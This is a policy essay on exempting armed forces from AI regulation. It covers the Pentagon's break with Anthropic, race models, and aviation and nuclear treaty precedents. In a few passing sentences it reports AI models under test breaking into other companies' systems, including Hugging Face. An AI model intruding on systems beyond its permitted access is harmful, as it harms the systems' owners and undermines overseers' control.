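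Michael said on 10 September that the Pentagon had already moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude and would move the rest by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other parts of the government still want the company's products. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made its newest cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, available to approved US public-sector security teams on a government cloud.

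### What rival suppliers accepted

Google and xAI, which makes Grok, agreed to allow "all lawful uses" of their models before OpenAI did, and also removed some of the models' restrictions. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the same clause for GenAI.mil in February 2026, after months of worrying about how its employees would react. OpenAI kept its standard safeguards, so ChatGPT could still refuse some requests. Some employees wanted the deal partly to keep Grok from gaining an advantage.

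On 27 February, the day of Trump's order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He said the Pentagon already reflected both principles in law and policy, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms. These limits sound very similar to the ones Anthropic had just lost its contract over, and neither side explained the difference at the time.

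One possible explanation is that OpenAI mostly restated limits the Pentagon already accepted, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law or Pentagon policy changed. But the principles OpenAI published in July sound firmer. They allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

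Outsiders can't easily check what the contracts require. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a heavily redacted contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained it through a lawsuit in which it had asked only for final contracts. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that it was an early draft and that the company rejected the phrase. Even if OpenAI is right, the Pentagon asked for a model with fewer safeguards than the public gets.

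### A company's terms in place of a law

Anthropic could enforce its limits only by going to court or ending the contract. If a military unit had used Claude to sift through Americans' private data, the company would probably have learned about it from news reports.

The Pentagon could also escape the limits by changing suppliers, and most of the switch took about half a year. Michael said the department should never have relied on a single model, whoever made it. Using several models is good procurement practice, but it also means that no supplier can hold the department to a limit for long if its rivals will drop it.

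If a law imposed the same limit on every supplier, armed forces could not avoid the limit by switching suppliers. The law would have to omit the military exclusions that most AI laws contain, and in the United States it would probably have to be federal. But Congress could then bind the Pentagon directly, and soldiers would not have to learn the limits from a supplier's terms.

The Pentagon's supporters have a good argument against letting AI companies set limits on military use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute objects to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives and cannot remove them, and a different company might use the same power to impose much worse limits. But this argument supports having elected legislators set the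 limits rather than removing them altogether. OpenAI similarly says that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone, and that it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

The appeals court's ruling may also weaken civilian law's influence on military AI. The majority held that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On that reasoning, the Pentagon might exclude a company for building in a restriction that a civilian safety law required. The court did not decide that question, and the full court may still replace the ruling. While the ruling stands, a company that wants military business has a reason to leave its civilian safeguards out of the military version.

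Anthropic's stand did start a public debate about two limits that had been buried in contracts, and its largest rival now says it has similar limits.

### How military demand changes civilian AI

Armies also influence companies. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 paper by AI researchers, warns that military demand and research funding can shape civilian AI and threaten the openness of research.

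AI companies now work closely with the Pentagon. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in July 2025 Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". These became the basis of the AI tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher quoted in the article, says that company engineers are working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

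The money alone probably does not determine what the largest companies work on. The four contracts are worth at most $800 million in total, a tiny fraction of what private investors put into US AI each year. University laboratories are more easily influenced, because a single defence grant can fund much of a small group's work. A researcher who depends on one may choose problems that interest the military, and may not be free to publish the results. This would also hurt civilian regulators, who rely on published research to know what AI systems can do and how they fail.

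The threat of exclusion may matter more to large companies than the contracts do. Lin's ruling blocked Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors, but contractors that rely on Claude for government work still risk breaching their contracts. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals court's decision puts any US company at risk of punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, but its competitors have seen what happened to it after it refused.

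## What remains dangerous when armed forces are exempt

Civilian rules can make some military systems more reliable, but they do not govern how armed forces use those systems. Critics of an exemption think this leaves the central danger in place, because militaries hold the most destructive capabilities, rivalry pushes states to accept more risk than companies would, and secrecy hides failures. Trager and colleagues largely accept the first two claims and still want to regulate companies first, so much of the dispute is about what follows from those claims.

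### Weapons that armies already have

When AI models under test broke into other companies' systems in 2026, the harm was limited to computers. A similar failure in a system that advises on the use of missiles could start a war. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of an AI adviser that misreads intelligence data, concludes that a rival is about to attack and recommends striking first. Some systems would be dangerous even if they worked perfectly. For example, if an AI system let one state find all of a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival might launch them in a crisis for fear of losing them.

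A frontier model might let people without an arsenal do harm comparable to an army's, for instance by helping them design a pathogen or attack a power grid, and there are far more such people than armies. Armies also control their most dangerous weapons with guards, launch codes and chains of command.

Critics can answer that those safeguards sometimes fail. Pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons that the US government developed. Stafford and colleagues point out that stealing a cyberweapon's code gives the thief the weapon itself, without the factory needed to build a missile from a stolen design. A law that stops private groups from building such tools therefore protects the public less if an exempt agency builds and loses them.

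### Why states might accept more risk

Military leaders often describe AI as a race. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 predicts a race "for the foreseeable future" in which "speed wins", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. The memo from the Department of War (2026) gave its flagship projects six months to demonstrate something with real users, and gave every military department, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three more projects to follow quickly. A later strategy, for running language models and AI agents on warships and with Marine units, also treats moving too slowly as the greater risk, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

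Companies also race each other, and armies have their own reasons for caution, since an unreliable weapon can kill the soldiers who use it. Stafford and colleagues note that major military powers had so far held back from fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of horrific mistakes.

A military race differs from a commercial one mainly because a state that falls behind may lose a war, whereas a company may lose its investors' money. During the Second World War, the US military moved to new aircraft so quickly that accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people, a death toll that would have put any airline out of business.

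States have also accepted risks to everyone else. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could respond even if communications broke down. He knew this made unintended nuclear war more likely.

### A model of the race

Stafford and colleagues use game theory to work out when states would make this kind of trade. In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology for a decisive military or political advantage. The race goes in rounds:

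1. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology, and each can see the other's level.
2. Each decides whether to deploy the technology now or wait. A state that deploys can choose any version up to its own level of knowledge.
3. A more powerful version is more likely to win. But a version at the limit of what a state knows is more likely to cause a disaster than one a level below it, which the state has had longer to understand.
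4. The round ends with a winner, with a disaster that harms both states, or with neither. If neither happens, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and the race continues.

A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. If both states deploy in the same round, the one with the more powerful version gets the first try.

In the model, each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing, and the loser's loss is between 0 and 1 and is called enmity. Even bitter enemies would therefore rather lose than have a disaster, just as two nuclear powers might each prefer a world led by the other to a nuclear war.

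The table is a simplified illustration with invented numbers. Enmity is 0.5, and a state that does not win at once is assumed to lose later, so the expected cost is the chance of a disaster plus half the chance that nothing is decided.

| State's position | What it does | Disaster | Wins | Nothing decided | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind (level 1) | Waits | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
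| Behind (level 1) | Deploys the basic version | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Caught up (level 2) | Deploys the basic version | 1% | 39% | 60% | 0.31 |
| Caught up (level 2) | Deploys the advanced version | 10% | 45% | 45% | 0.325 |

The state that is behind does better by deploying (0.40) than by waiting (0.50), although deploying carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. If the state catches up, its best choice is still the basic version, but it now understands that version well enough to cut the risk to 1 percent.

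A state that is behind does not always gamble. If enmity were only 0.2, its loss would be 0.22 from deploying and 0.20 from waiting, so it would wait. It would also wait if it were so far behind that the basic version had only a 2 percent chance of winning, because its loss from deploying would then be 0.54. The danger comes from a state that is behind but could still win and badly wants to. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. Runners who are level can hope to win honestly, and those far behind give up.

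The leader may also react, by deploying a riskier version earlier than it would like, to end the race before the other state causes a disaster. These results are close to a best case, because Stafford and colleagues look at the outcome with the lowest risk whenever the model allows several.

The model also assumes that each state knows how far the other has progressed. In practice, states often guess, and a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, as *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) explains. Enmity matters most because, whenever it has an effect, more enmity increases the risk. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between the United States and China to intensify.

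This is a good explanation of how rivalry could make states reckless, but it is not evidence that they are more reckless than companies. The same reasoning applies to two firms competing for a market that only one can win. It applies less well when competition is ongoing and whoever falls behind can catch up later.

Rivals can sometimes agree not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the pact because it would not benefit from breaking it. But such a pact would have to cover military technology, which an exemption leaves out.

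### What the Trinity test shows about state risk-taking

The best-known example of a state risking everyone's lives is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first atomic explosion. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to keep the reaction going, it could burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

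Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, calculated that the bomb would not get hot enough to ignite the atmosphere. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the physicists could not rule this out, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The test went ahead two months after Germany surrendered, even though fear of a German bomb had helped to start the project.

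Bethe would have disputed that this was much of a gamble. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said he "didn't believe it from the first minute". Later work supports him. In 1946, Teller and two colleagues calculated that the hot air would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, and measurements in the 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than they had assumed.

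Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists for checking but is unhappy with how they did it. Wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculation, and the people who made it wanted the bomb to work. Ord thinks the chance of a serious error should have been below 1 percent, and he doubts that it was. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists misjudged which form of lithium would contribute to the explosion in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. The bomb released three times the energy they had predicted, although they had spent much longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion than the wartime physicists had.

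Trinity is therefore evidence that a state can let a few people decide in secret whether a risk to everyone is small enough, but it is only weak evidence that states knowingly accept large risks of catastrophe. People in the AI industry still draw that second conclusion. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks American AI companies could coordinate with one another fairly easily, but he is more worried about an arms race with China, in which he expects "terribly excessive safety risks", according to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*.

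### Failures that outsiders never see

A judge can discover that a chatbot invented a court case by looking it up, but there may be nobody who can check whether a targeting system has picked out the wrong person. Sullivan cites military researchers who found that misidentification caused about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012. One recurring cause was that people tend to see what they expect. An analyst who trusts an AI system could make the same mistake by seeing what the system's answer led them to expect.

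Some failures are also hard to find in tests. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a model trained on vehicles in forests that misidentifies them in the desert. If the army never tested the model in a desert, the failure might first appear in combat, where commanders have little time to work out what went wrong and may not want to report it. Classification and the state secrets privilege can then hide the failure from courts and researchers.

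A defence ministry could reply that it can know about its systems' failures without disclosing them to the public. Military researchers evidently did study misidentification, and an army that wants to win has a strong reason to find its own errors. Companies also miss failures, as OpenAI did when its models broke into Hugging Face.

But that intrusion became public, and Anthropic then searched its records. A secret military failure would be less likely to prompt such a search. Even if the army fixed its system, a bank or an allied army using the same model might never learn of the fault. Secrecy can also hide a problem from the people working on it. Wiescher and Langanke report that the scientists who measured nitrogen fusion in the 1950s were not directly told why anyone wanted the data.

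### What "half" of the problem could mean

Regulating companies first could cover half of all AI systems without removing half the danger, because the number of systems is a poor measure of danger. Most of the millions of people who can use GenAI.mil probably do paperwork with it, while a single targeting system can contribute to thousands of deaths.

It could also mean half of the risk, which makes sense when harms add up. If civilian rules prevent a thousand frauds, the people who would have been defrauded are better off whatever armies do. Civilian rules would address most fraud, and probably most terrorism by private groups, because the people responsible mostly use commercial or freely available models. They would do much less about unlawful killing or escalation in war.

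Regulating civilian AI might do little to reduce the risk of loss of control while armed forces are exempt. If one uncontrolled system anywhere is enough for a catastrophe, civilian rules cannot bring the risk below that posed by an exempt military programme.

Suppose, for illustration, that civilian AI has a 4 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe and military AI an independent 2 percent chance. The chance that at least one causes it is 1 − (0.96 × 0.98), or about 5.9 percent. Perfect civilian rules would reduce this to 2 percent, which is a large improvement, but they could reduce it further only if they also made military systems safer. If the military chance were 20 percent, the same rules would reduce the total only from about 23 percent to 20 percent.

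When any one party can act alone, the party most optimistic about the risks decides for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It happened in 1939, when physicists realised that splitting uranium might start a chain reaction. Ord describes a meeting in New York at which Leo Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to keep the research secret and Enrico Fermi wanted to publish it. Fermi accepted the majority's decision, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France, whom Szilard had also asked to keep quiet, published anyway. On 29 April, a week after the team's second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project then began in the war office. An exempt defence ministry under pressure to move quickly could easily be the most optimistic party.

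Rules with a large gap can still reduce the number of parties developing a dangerous technology, which leaves fewer programmes that could go wrong. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, but *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the ban still mattered. Only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists could not openly work on them.

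### Adding up what remains

A simple formula helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Set the total risk before regulation at 1, and let *c* be the civilian share and *m* the military share. The rules remove a fraction *e* of the civilian risk. Spillover, *s*, is the fraction of the military risk that civilian rules remove indirectly. Displacement, *d*, is the fraction by which military risk grows because dangerous work moves to the exempt sector. Then:

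Remaining risk = *c*(1 − *e*) + *m*(1 − *s* + *d*)

In an invented example, civilian risk (*c*) is 0.6, military risk (*m*) is 0.4, and the rules remove half the civilian risk (*e* = 0.5), with no spillover or displacement. Civilian risk falls to 0.3 and military risk stays at 0.4, leaving a total of 0.7.

If *d* is 0.3, military risk grows from 0.4 to 0.52. Adding the remaining 0.3 of civilian risk brings the total to 0.82. The rules removed 0.3 of civilian risk, but 0.12 of that returns as military risk. If *d* is 0.75, military risk reaches 0.7 and the total returns to 1, its level before the rules. Spillover lowers military risk, so if *s* were 0.2 and *d* were 0, military risk would fall to 0.32 and the total to 0.62.

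The result also depends heavily on the danger in question. The next table keeps *e* at 0.5 and changes the shares, which are again invented.

| Main worry | Civilian share | Military share | Risk left without spillover or displacement | Displacement that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and terrorism by private users | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 4.5 |
| A mixture of dangers | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
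| Killing and escalation in war | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | About 0.06 |

Someone who mainly fears fraud and terrorism can almost ignore displacement, because military risk would have to grow by 450 percent to cancel the gain from regulating civilian AI. The gain is small for someone who mainly fears war, and growth of about 6 percent in military risk would cancel it.

### How large spillover and displacement might be

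There seem to be no published measurements of either number. The best evidence on spillover is Claude Gov, a military version that kept the developer's training but not several other safeguards. This suggests that *s* is positive for accidents and close to zero for deliberate harm.

The appeals court's ruling on Anthropic may reduce it further, because the judges counted Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions against the company, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

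Spillover could even be harmful. In Stafford and colleagues' model, making a technology safer sometimes raises the total risk, because states become willing to deploy versions they had been afraid to use. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, both hold back at first and use a safer version once they are level. Research that cut that chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This is less of a concern between bitter enemies, who would deploy the dangerous version anyway and so gain from any improvement in its safety.

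Whether regulation pushes civilian AI work into the military probably depends on the kind of rule. A duty to hire an auditor makes civilian work more expensive but leaves it legal, so a company has little reason to move the work to a defence ministry. But if a rule bans training civilian models above a certain size, a company might train a larger one for the military instead, and the ban would free up chips and engineers to do it. The Pentagon's request for $46 billion for its "sovereign AI arsenal" suggests that it might be willing to pay for them.

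The nearest real case is the Pentagon's switch from Anthropic to suppliers with looser terms, but it does not show that regulation pushes civilian research into the military. The work was already military, and it moved because of a contract dispute, not a civilian law. Public use of Claude surged after the break, as Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, so Anthropic kept its civilian business even as it lost the military work.

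*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* describes another route, in which defence programmes recruit civilian researchers or absorb university laboratories. It gives no figures, and the cause it describes is military demand, which would exist without civilian rules. For now, a reasonable guess is that *d* is small for audits and reporting duties and could be large for bans. If so, the strictest civilian rules most need a military counterpart.

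### The worry that an exclusion becomes permanent

The formula describes a single moment, but many critics worry more about what happens afterwards. Once a law exempts armed forces, defence ministries and their suppliers organise their work around the exemption and will defend it. People who wanted the law because of fraud or unsafe products have got it and may stop campaigning. Those who care about military AI then have to start again with fewer allies. The EU has already amended the article containing its military exemption but left the exemption unchanged.

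A civilian law can also make delay on a military one look harmless. Governments could postpone the military law and point to the civilian one as proof that they were acting. Trager made a similar point about AI summits on the Just Security podcast in early 2024, saying that leaders feel less pressure to achieve anything at one summit when the next is only six months away.

Supporters of regulating companies first reply that waiting for a military agreement would leave both companies and armies unregulated, perhaps for a very long time. Trager said on the podcast that he knew of no convincing case of major powers limiting the development of a technology when they had no military substitute for it. When they gave up biological weapons, they had nuclear ones. He thought limiting the spread of autonomous weapons was more promising than limiting the great powers themselves.

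If major powers never accept limits on military AI, a plan to regulate civilian AI first will end up regulating only civilian AI. Critics can fairly say that this makes the promise to regulate military AI later worth little. But it does not strengthen the case for waiting for a comprehensive agreement, because that would require the same powers to accept the same limits.

The earlier numbers can be used to calculate how likely a comprehensive agreement must be to justify waiting for it. Suppose it would halve both civilian and military risk, leaving 0.5, and that its failure would leave the full risk of 1. Civilian rules alone leave 0.7 if they displace no work, so waiting is better only if the comprehensive agreement has more than a 60 percent chance of success. If civilian rules displaced enough work to leave 0.82, that threshold would fall to 36 percent. Both thresholds assume the worst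 case, in which military rules never follow civilian ones. If military rules might follow, the agreement would need a higher chance of success to justify waiting.

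## What aviation, nuclear and chemical treaties show

Governments have regulated dangerous dual-use technologies before, and that history offers some evidence about whether military rules ever follow civilian ones. Trager and colleagues argue that the success of the aviation and shipping regimes makes a similar one for civilian AI more credible. Critics can point to nuclear material, since international rules still don't cover most of what could go into a bomb. The chemical weapons treaty is the main example of one that dealt with armies and industry together.

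| Technology | What the main treaty covered first | Whether military uses came later |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Civil aircraft (1944) | Only the use of weapons against civil aircraft, agreed in 1984 |
| Nuclear material | Peaceful material in states without nuclear weapons (1968) | Not in the same treaty, though separate treaties limited the US and Russian arsenals until 2026 |
| Chemicals | Military stockpiles and civilian industry together (1993) | Covered from the start |

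### Civil aircraft, and the missiles that hit them

Fifty-two governments negotiated the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, in about a month. Article 3 limits it to civil aircraft and excludes planes in military, customs and police services, which it calls "state aircraft".

The exclusion has two small exceptions. A state aircraft may not fly over another country without permission, and governments that write rules for their state aircraft must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft". But the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that audits how well countries oversee their airlines, has no authority over how an air force maintains its bombers or trains its pilots.

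Trager and colleagues, using Aviation Safety Network data, report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 under this system, although the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. The network's yearly series counts fatal accidents of airliners with room for at least 14 passengers and leaves out corporate jets and military transports, according to Our World in Data's *Fatal airliner accidents per million commercial flights* (2024), so the figures can't show whether military flying became safer. The network's first count for 2019 was lower, at 20 fatal accidents and 283 deaths, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Data Show 2019 Was 7th Safest Year in Commercial Aviation* (2020). The network may have added cases later.

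1944 is an awkward starting point because it was a war year and the convention did not come into force until April 1947. A rate is also more informative than a count. Airlines made 38.3 million scheduled departures in 2019, according to ICAO's *The World of Air Transport in 2019*, so 23 fatal accidents is roughly one for every 1.7 million flights.

That record is extraordinary, but jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts would have improved safety under almost any treaty. Trager and colleagues themselves write that much of the direct effect on safety comes from national regulators, airlines and airports, while ICAO sets minimum standards. The record does show that a regime for civil aircraft can work for decades without covering military ones.

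The exclusion became a problem when air forces shot at airliners. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. The plane had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Alaska to Seoul. The following May, ICAO's members unanimously adopted a new article, 3 bis, at a special session, as ICAO's *Amendment of Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984) records.

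Article 3 bis requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and from endangering the people on board when they intercept one. A state may still order an intruding plane to land and impose severe penalties for disobeying. The article also leaves states' rights under the UN Charter unchanged, including self-defence. It protects civilians from one kind of military action but does not regulate military aircraft.

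The American delegate said the ban would ensure that such tragedies did not happen again. Four years later, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ban was not yet in force, because it needed 102 ratifications and did not get them until 1998.

The rule has had one serious legal test. In July 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people, according to AP (2025). In May 2025, ICAO's governing council voted that Russia had failed to meet its obligations, in a case that Australia and the Netherlands had brought under Article 3 bis. It was the council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between members. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September, arguing that the convention does not apply during armed conflict, according to the American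 Society of International Law (ASIL). If the court agrees, Article 3 bis will not protect airliners during armed conflict, when they most need protection.

*Missiles Are Now Biggest Killer Of Fliers* (Michaels and Katz, 2024) reports that accidental shootdowns have been the leading cause of death in commercial aviation in recent years. They have killed more than 500 people since 2014, if the count includes the Azerbaijan Airlines jet that crashed in December 2024. The dead include 176 people on a Ukrainian airliner that ICAO describes as hit by two surface-to-air missiles in 2020. Shootdowns rank first partly because everything else about flying became so safe. Still, these deaths are the clearest harm from leaving armed forces out, and ICAO (2026) warned in September that the risk to civil aircraft was rising.

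Aviation resembles AI in that private inventors built the first aeroplanes. By 1944, however, air forces owned a large share of the world's aircraft. Treaty negotiators could exclude military planes because they are fairly easy to tell from civil ones. Aircraft are large, carry registration marks and take months to build. A commercial AI model is easier to convert to military use than an airliner, because a defence ministry can run a copy of the model on its own servers as soon as the developer agrees.

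Countries also have a strong reason to follow ICAO's standards, because their airlines need to land abroad. The proposed International AI Organization would try to create a similar incentive.

Article 3 bis may be a better model for AI than the rest of the convention. For example, states could agree never to let AI agents attack hospital computers, even if they haven't agreed on what armies may do with AI in general. Such a rule would be easier to negotiate than a limit on military AI, but harder to enforce than Article 3 bis. Investigators of flight 17 had missile fragments to examine, and a ruling still took almost 11 years. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network may leave nothing that identifies the army behind it.

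### Nuclear safeguards cover most countries but little of the material

Governments built nuclear weapons before anyone built a nuclear power station. When states agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, five countries already had the bomb, and the treaty let them keep it. Other members promised not to acquire one and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their compliance.

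The IAEA's checks are called safeguards. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count and weigh it, seal containers and install cameras, so that they would notice if enough for a bomb went missing. How much they can check depends on the country:

- Treaty members without nuclear weapons must put all material in peaceful activities under safeguards.
- The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection.
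- India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and safeguards there apply only to particular items and facilities.
- North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and has admitted no inspectors since 2009.

Even members without nuclear weapons have a military exception. They may take material out of normal safeguards to fuel a submarine, since a naval reactor is not a weapon.

Nearly every country has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. In June 2025, agreements were in force with 191 states. At the end of 2024, only three treaty members that needed a comprehensive agreement still lacked one, and according to the EU, two of them, Guinea and Somalia, have since brought theirs into force.

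Safeguards are meant to catch governments that cheat, while a separate treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, covers protection against theft. As adopted in 1980, it applied to material "used for peaceful purposes", mainly during international transport. An amendment agreed in 2005, which took effect in 2016, extended the duties to material in domestic use or storage and to the facilities that hold it. But the amended convention expressly excludes material that states use or keep for military purposes.

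Most weapons-usable nuclear material is therefore outside the security rules. *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap*, a 2015 report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, put the military share at 83 percent. States also do not routinely share information about how they protect their military material, as NTI points out in a related paper.

IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from an independent group of experts called the International Panel on Fissile Materials, has newer figures. They are in tonnes, for the beginning of 2025:

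| | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 1,240 | 570 | 1,810 |
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 | 1,240 (69%) |
| Under international safeguards or monitoring | About 8 | 165 | About 173 (10%) |

NTI seems to count everything in military hands, whereas IPFM leaves out material that governments have set aside for submarine fuel or promised not to use in weapons, so the fall from 83 to 69 percent does not mean that states have disarmed. IPFM's figures also show that material labelled civilian isn't always inspected. Of the 430 tonnes of plutonium not available for weapons, inspectors or foreign monitors cover only 165 tonnes, because most of the rest belongs to states that have nuclear weapons. The 165 tonnes include 15 in Russia that the United States has the right to monitor but probably no longer inspects.

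Weight is only a rough measure of danger, because danger also depends on how well the material is guarded. NTI's *Military Materials Security Study Group* calls the belief that military material is more secure than civilian material a common misconception. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the wall of the building that stores its highly enriched uranium, but took nothing. As far as is publicly known, no one has stolen enough military material for a bomb, so the security gap is a risk that has not yet led to a disaster.

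NTI once argued that nobody would trust an aviation system whose rules applied to only 15 percent of planes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security*. The comparison is odd because the Chicago Convention excludes all military planes and people still fly. Passengers can do so because they never have to board a military plane, but a city can't choose which country's storeroom a stolen bomb comes from. An uncontrolled military AI system would be like the bomb, because nobody could opt out of it.

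#### Why the military stocks stayed outside

World leaders could have closed the gap at four nuclear security summits between 2010 and 2016, but they concentrated on civilian material. According to a fact sheet from the 2014 summit, military stocks were sensitive and discussing them "could be an obstacle to achieving results" on civilian material (quoted in The Intercept's *Obama’s Nuclear Security Summit Overlooks 98 Percent of the World’s Bomb-Ready Uranium*, 2016).

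This argument is almost the same as the one for regulating civilian AI first, and it was partly right. During those years several countries, including Ukraine, gave up all their highly enriched uranium. But the summits ended in 2016 without a plan for the military stocks, and governments have since been taking material back. In October 2025 Russia formally left an agreement to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium. The United States had cancelled its own disposal programme that May and offered the plutonium to industry. IPFM adds that France intends to make any new weapons it needs from material released when it shrank its arsenal in the 1990s.

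Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every member to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. Separate treaties between the US and Russia, along with unilateral cuts, reduced the world's warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026. But *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the number in military stockpiles is rising again, by about 130 in a year. New START, the last treaty that limited the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

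Critics can fairly say that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of disarmament remains unkept after more than half a century. Supporters of a partial regime can reasonably answer that its safeguards still helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. American protection also persuaded many allies not to build a bomb. But if the treaty's negotiators had waited until the five nuclear powers agreed to disarm, there would probably still be no treaty.

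#### Counting uranium and counting models

AI differs from nuclear technology in its form and its pace of change, as well as in who built it first. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear weapons are physical objects that need large facilities, while AI is digital. AI also changes so quickly that a negotiated limit may be out of date before anyone signs it.

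Nuclear treaties are a good example of what physical evidence makes possible. A 1987 treaty banned a Soviet missile called the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors distinguished the two by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without taking anything apart. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what a neural network does by examining its internal parts, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

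Counting works for plutonium because if a government diverts some to a weapon, its civilian store is short by the same amount. When someone copies an AI model, the original stays where inspectors last saw it. The closest thing in AI to nuclear material is the specialised chip. Trager and colleagues note that only one owner can possess a chip at a time, which makes computing power easier to control than algorithms or data. But inspectors who counted every chip would know only how much computing a country could do, not whether it was for civilian or military use.

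Civilian nuclear technology can also become military, but slowly. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had to run the reactor, build a plant to separate the plutonium and then design the device, which took well over a decade. This gave other governments time to notice, though they failed to stop it. An AI developer's customer might be able to move a copied model to a weapons programme without such a delay.

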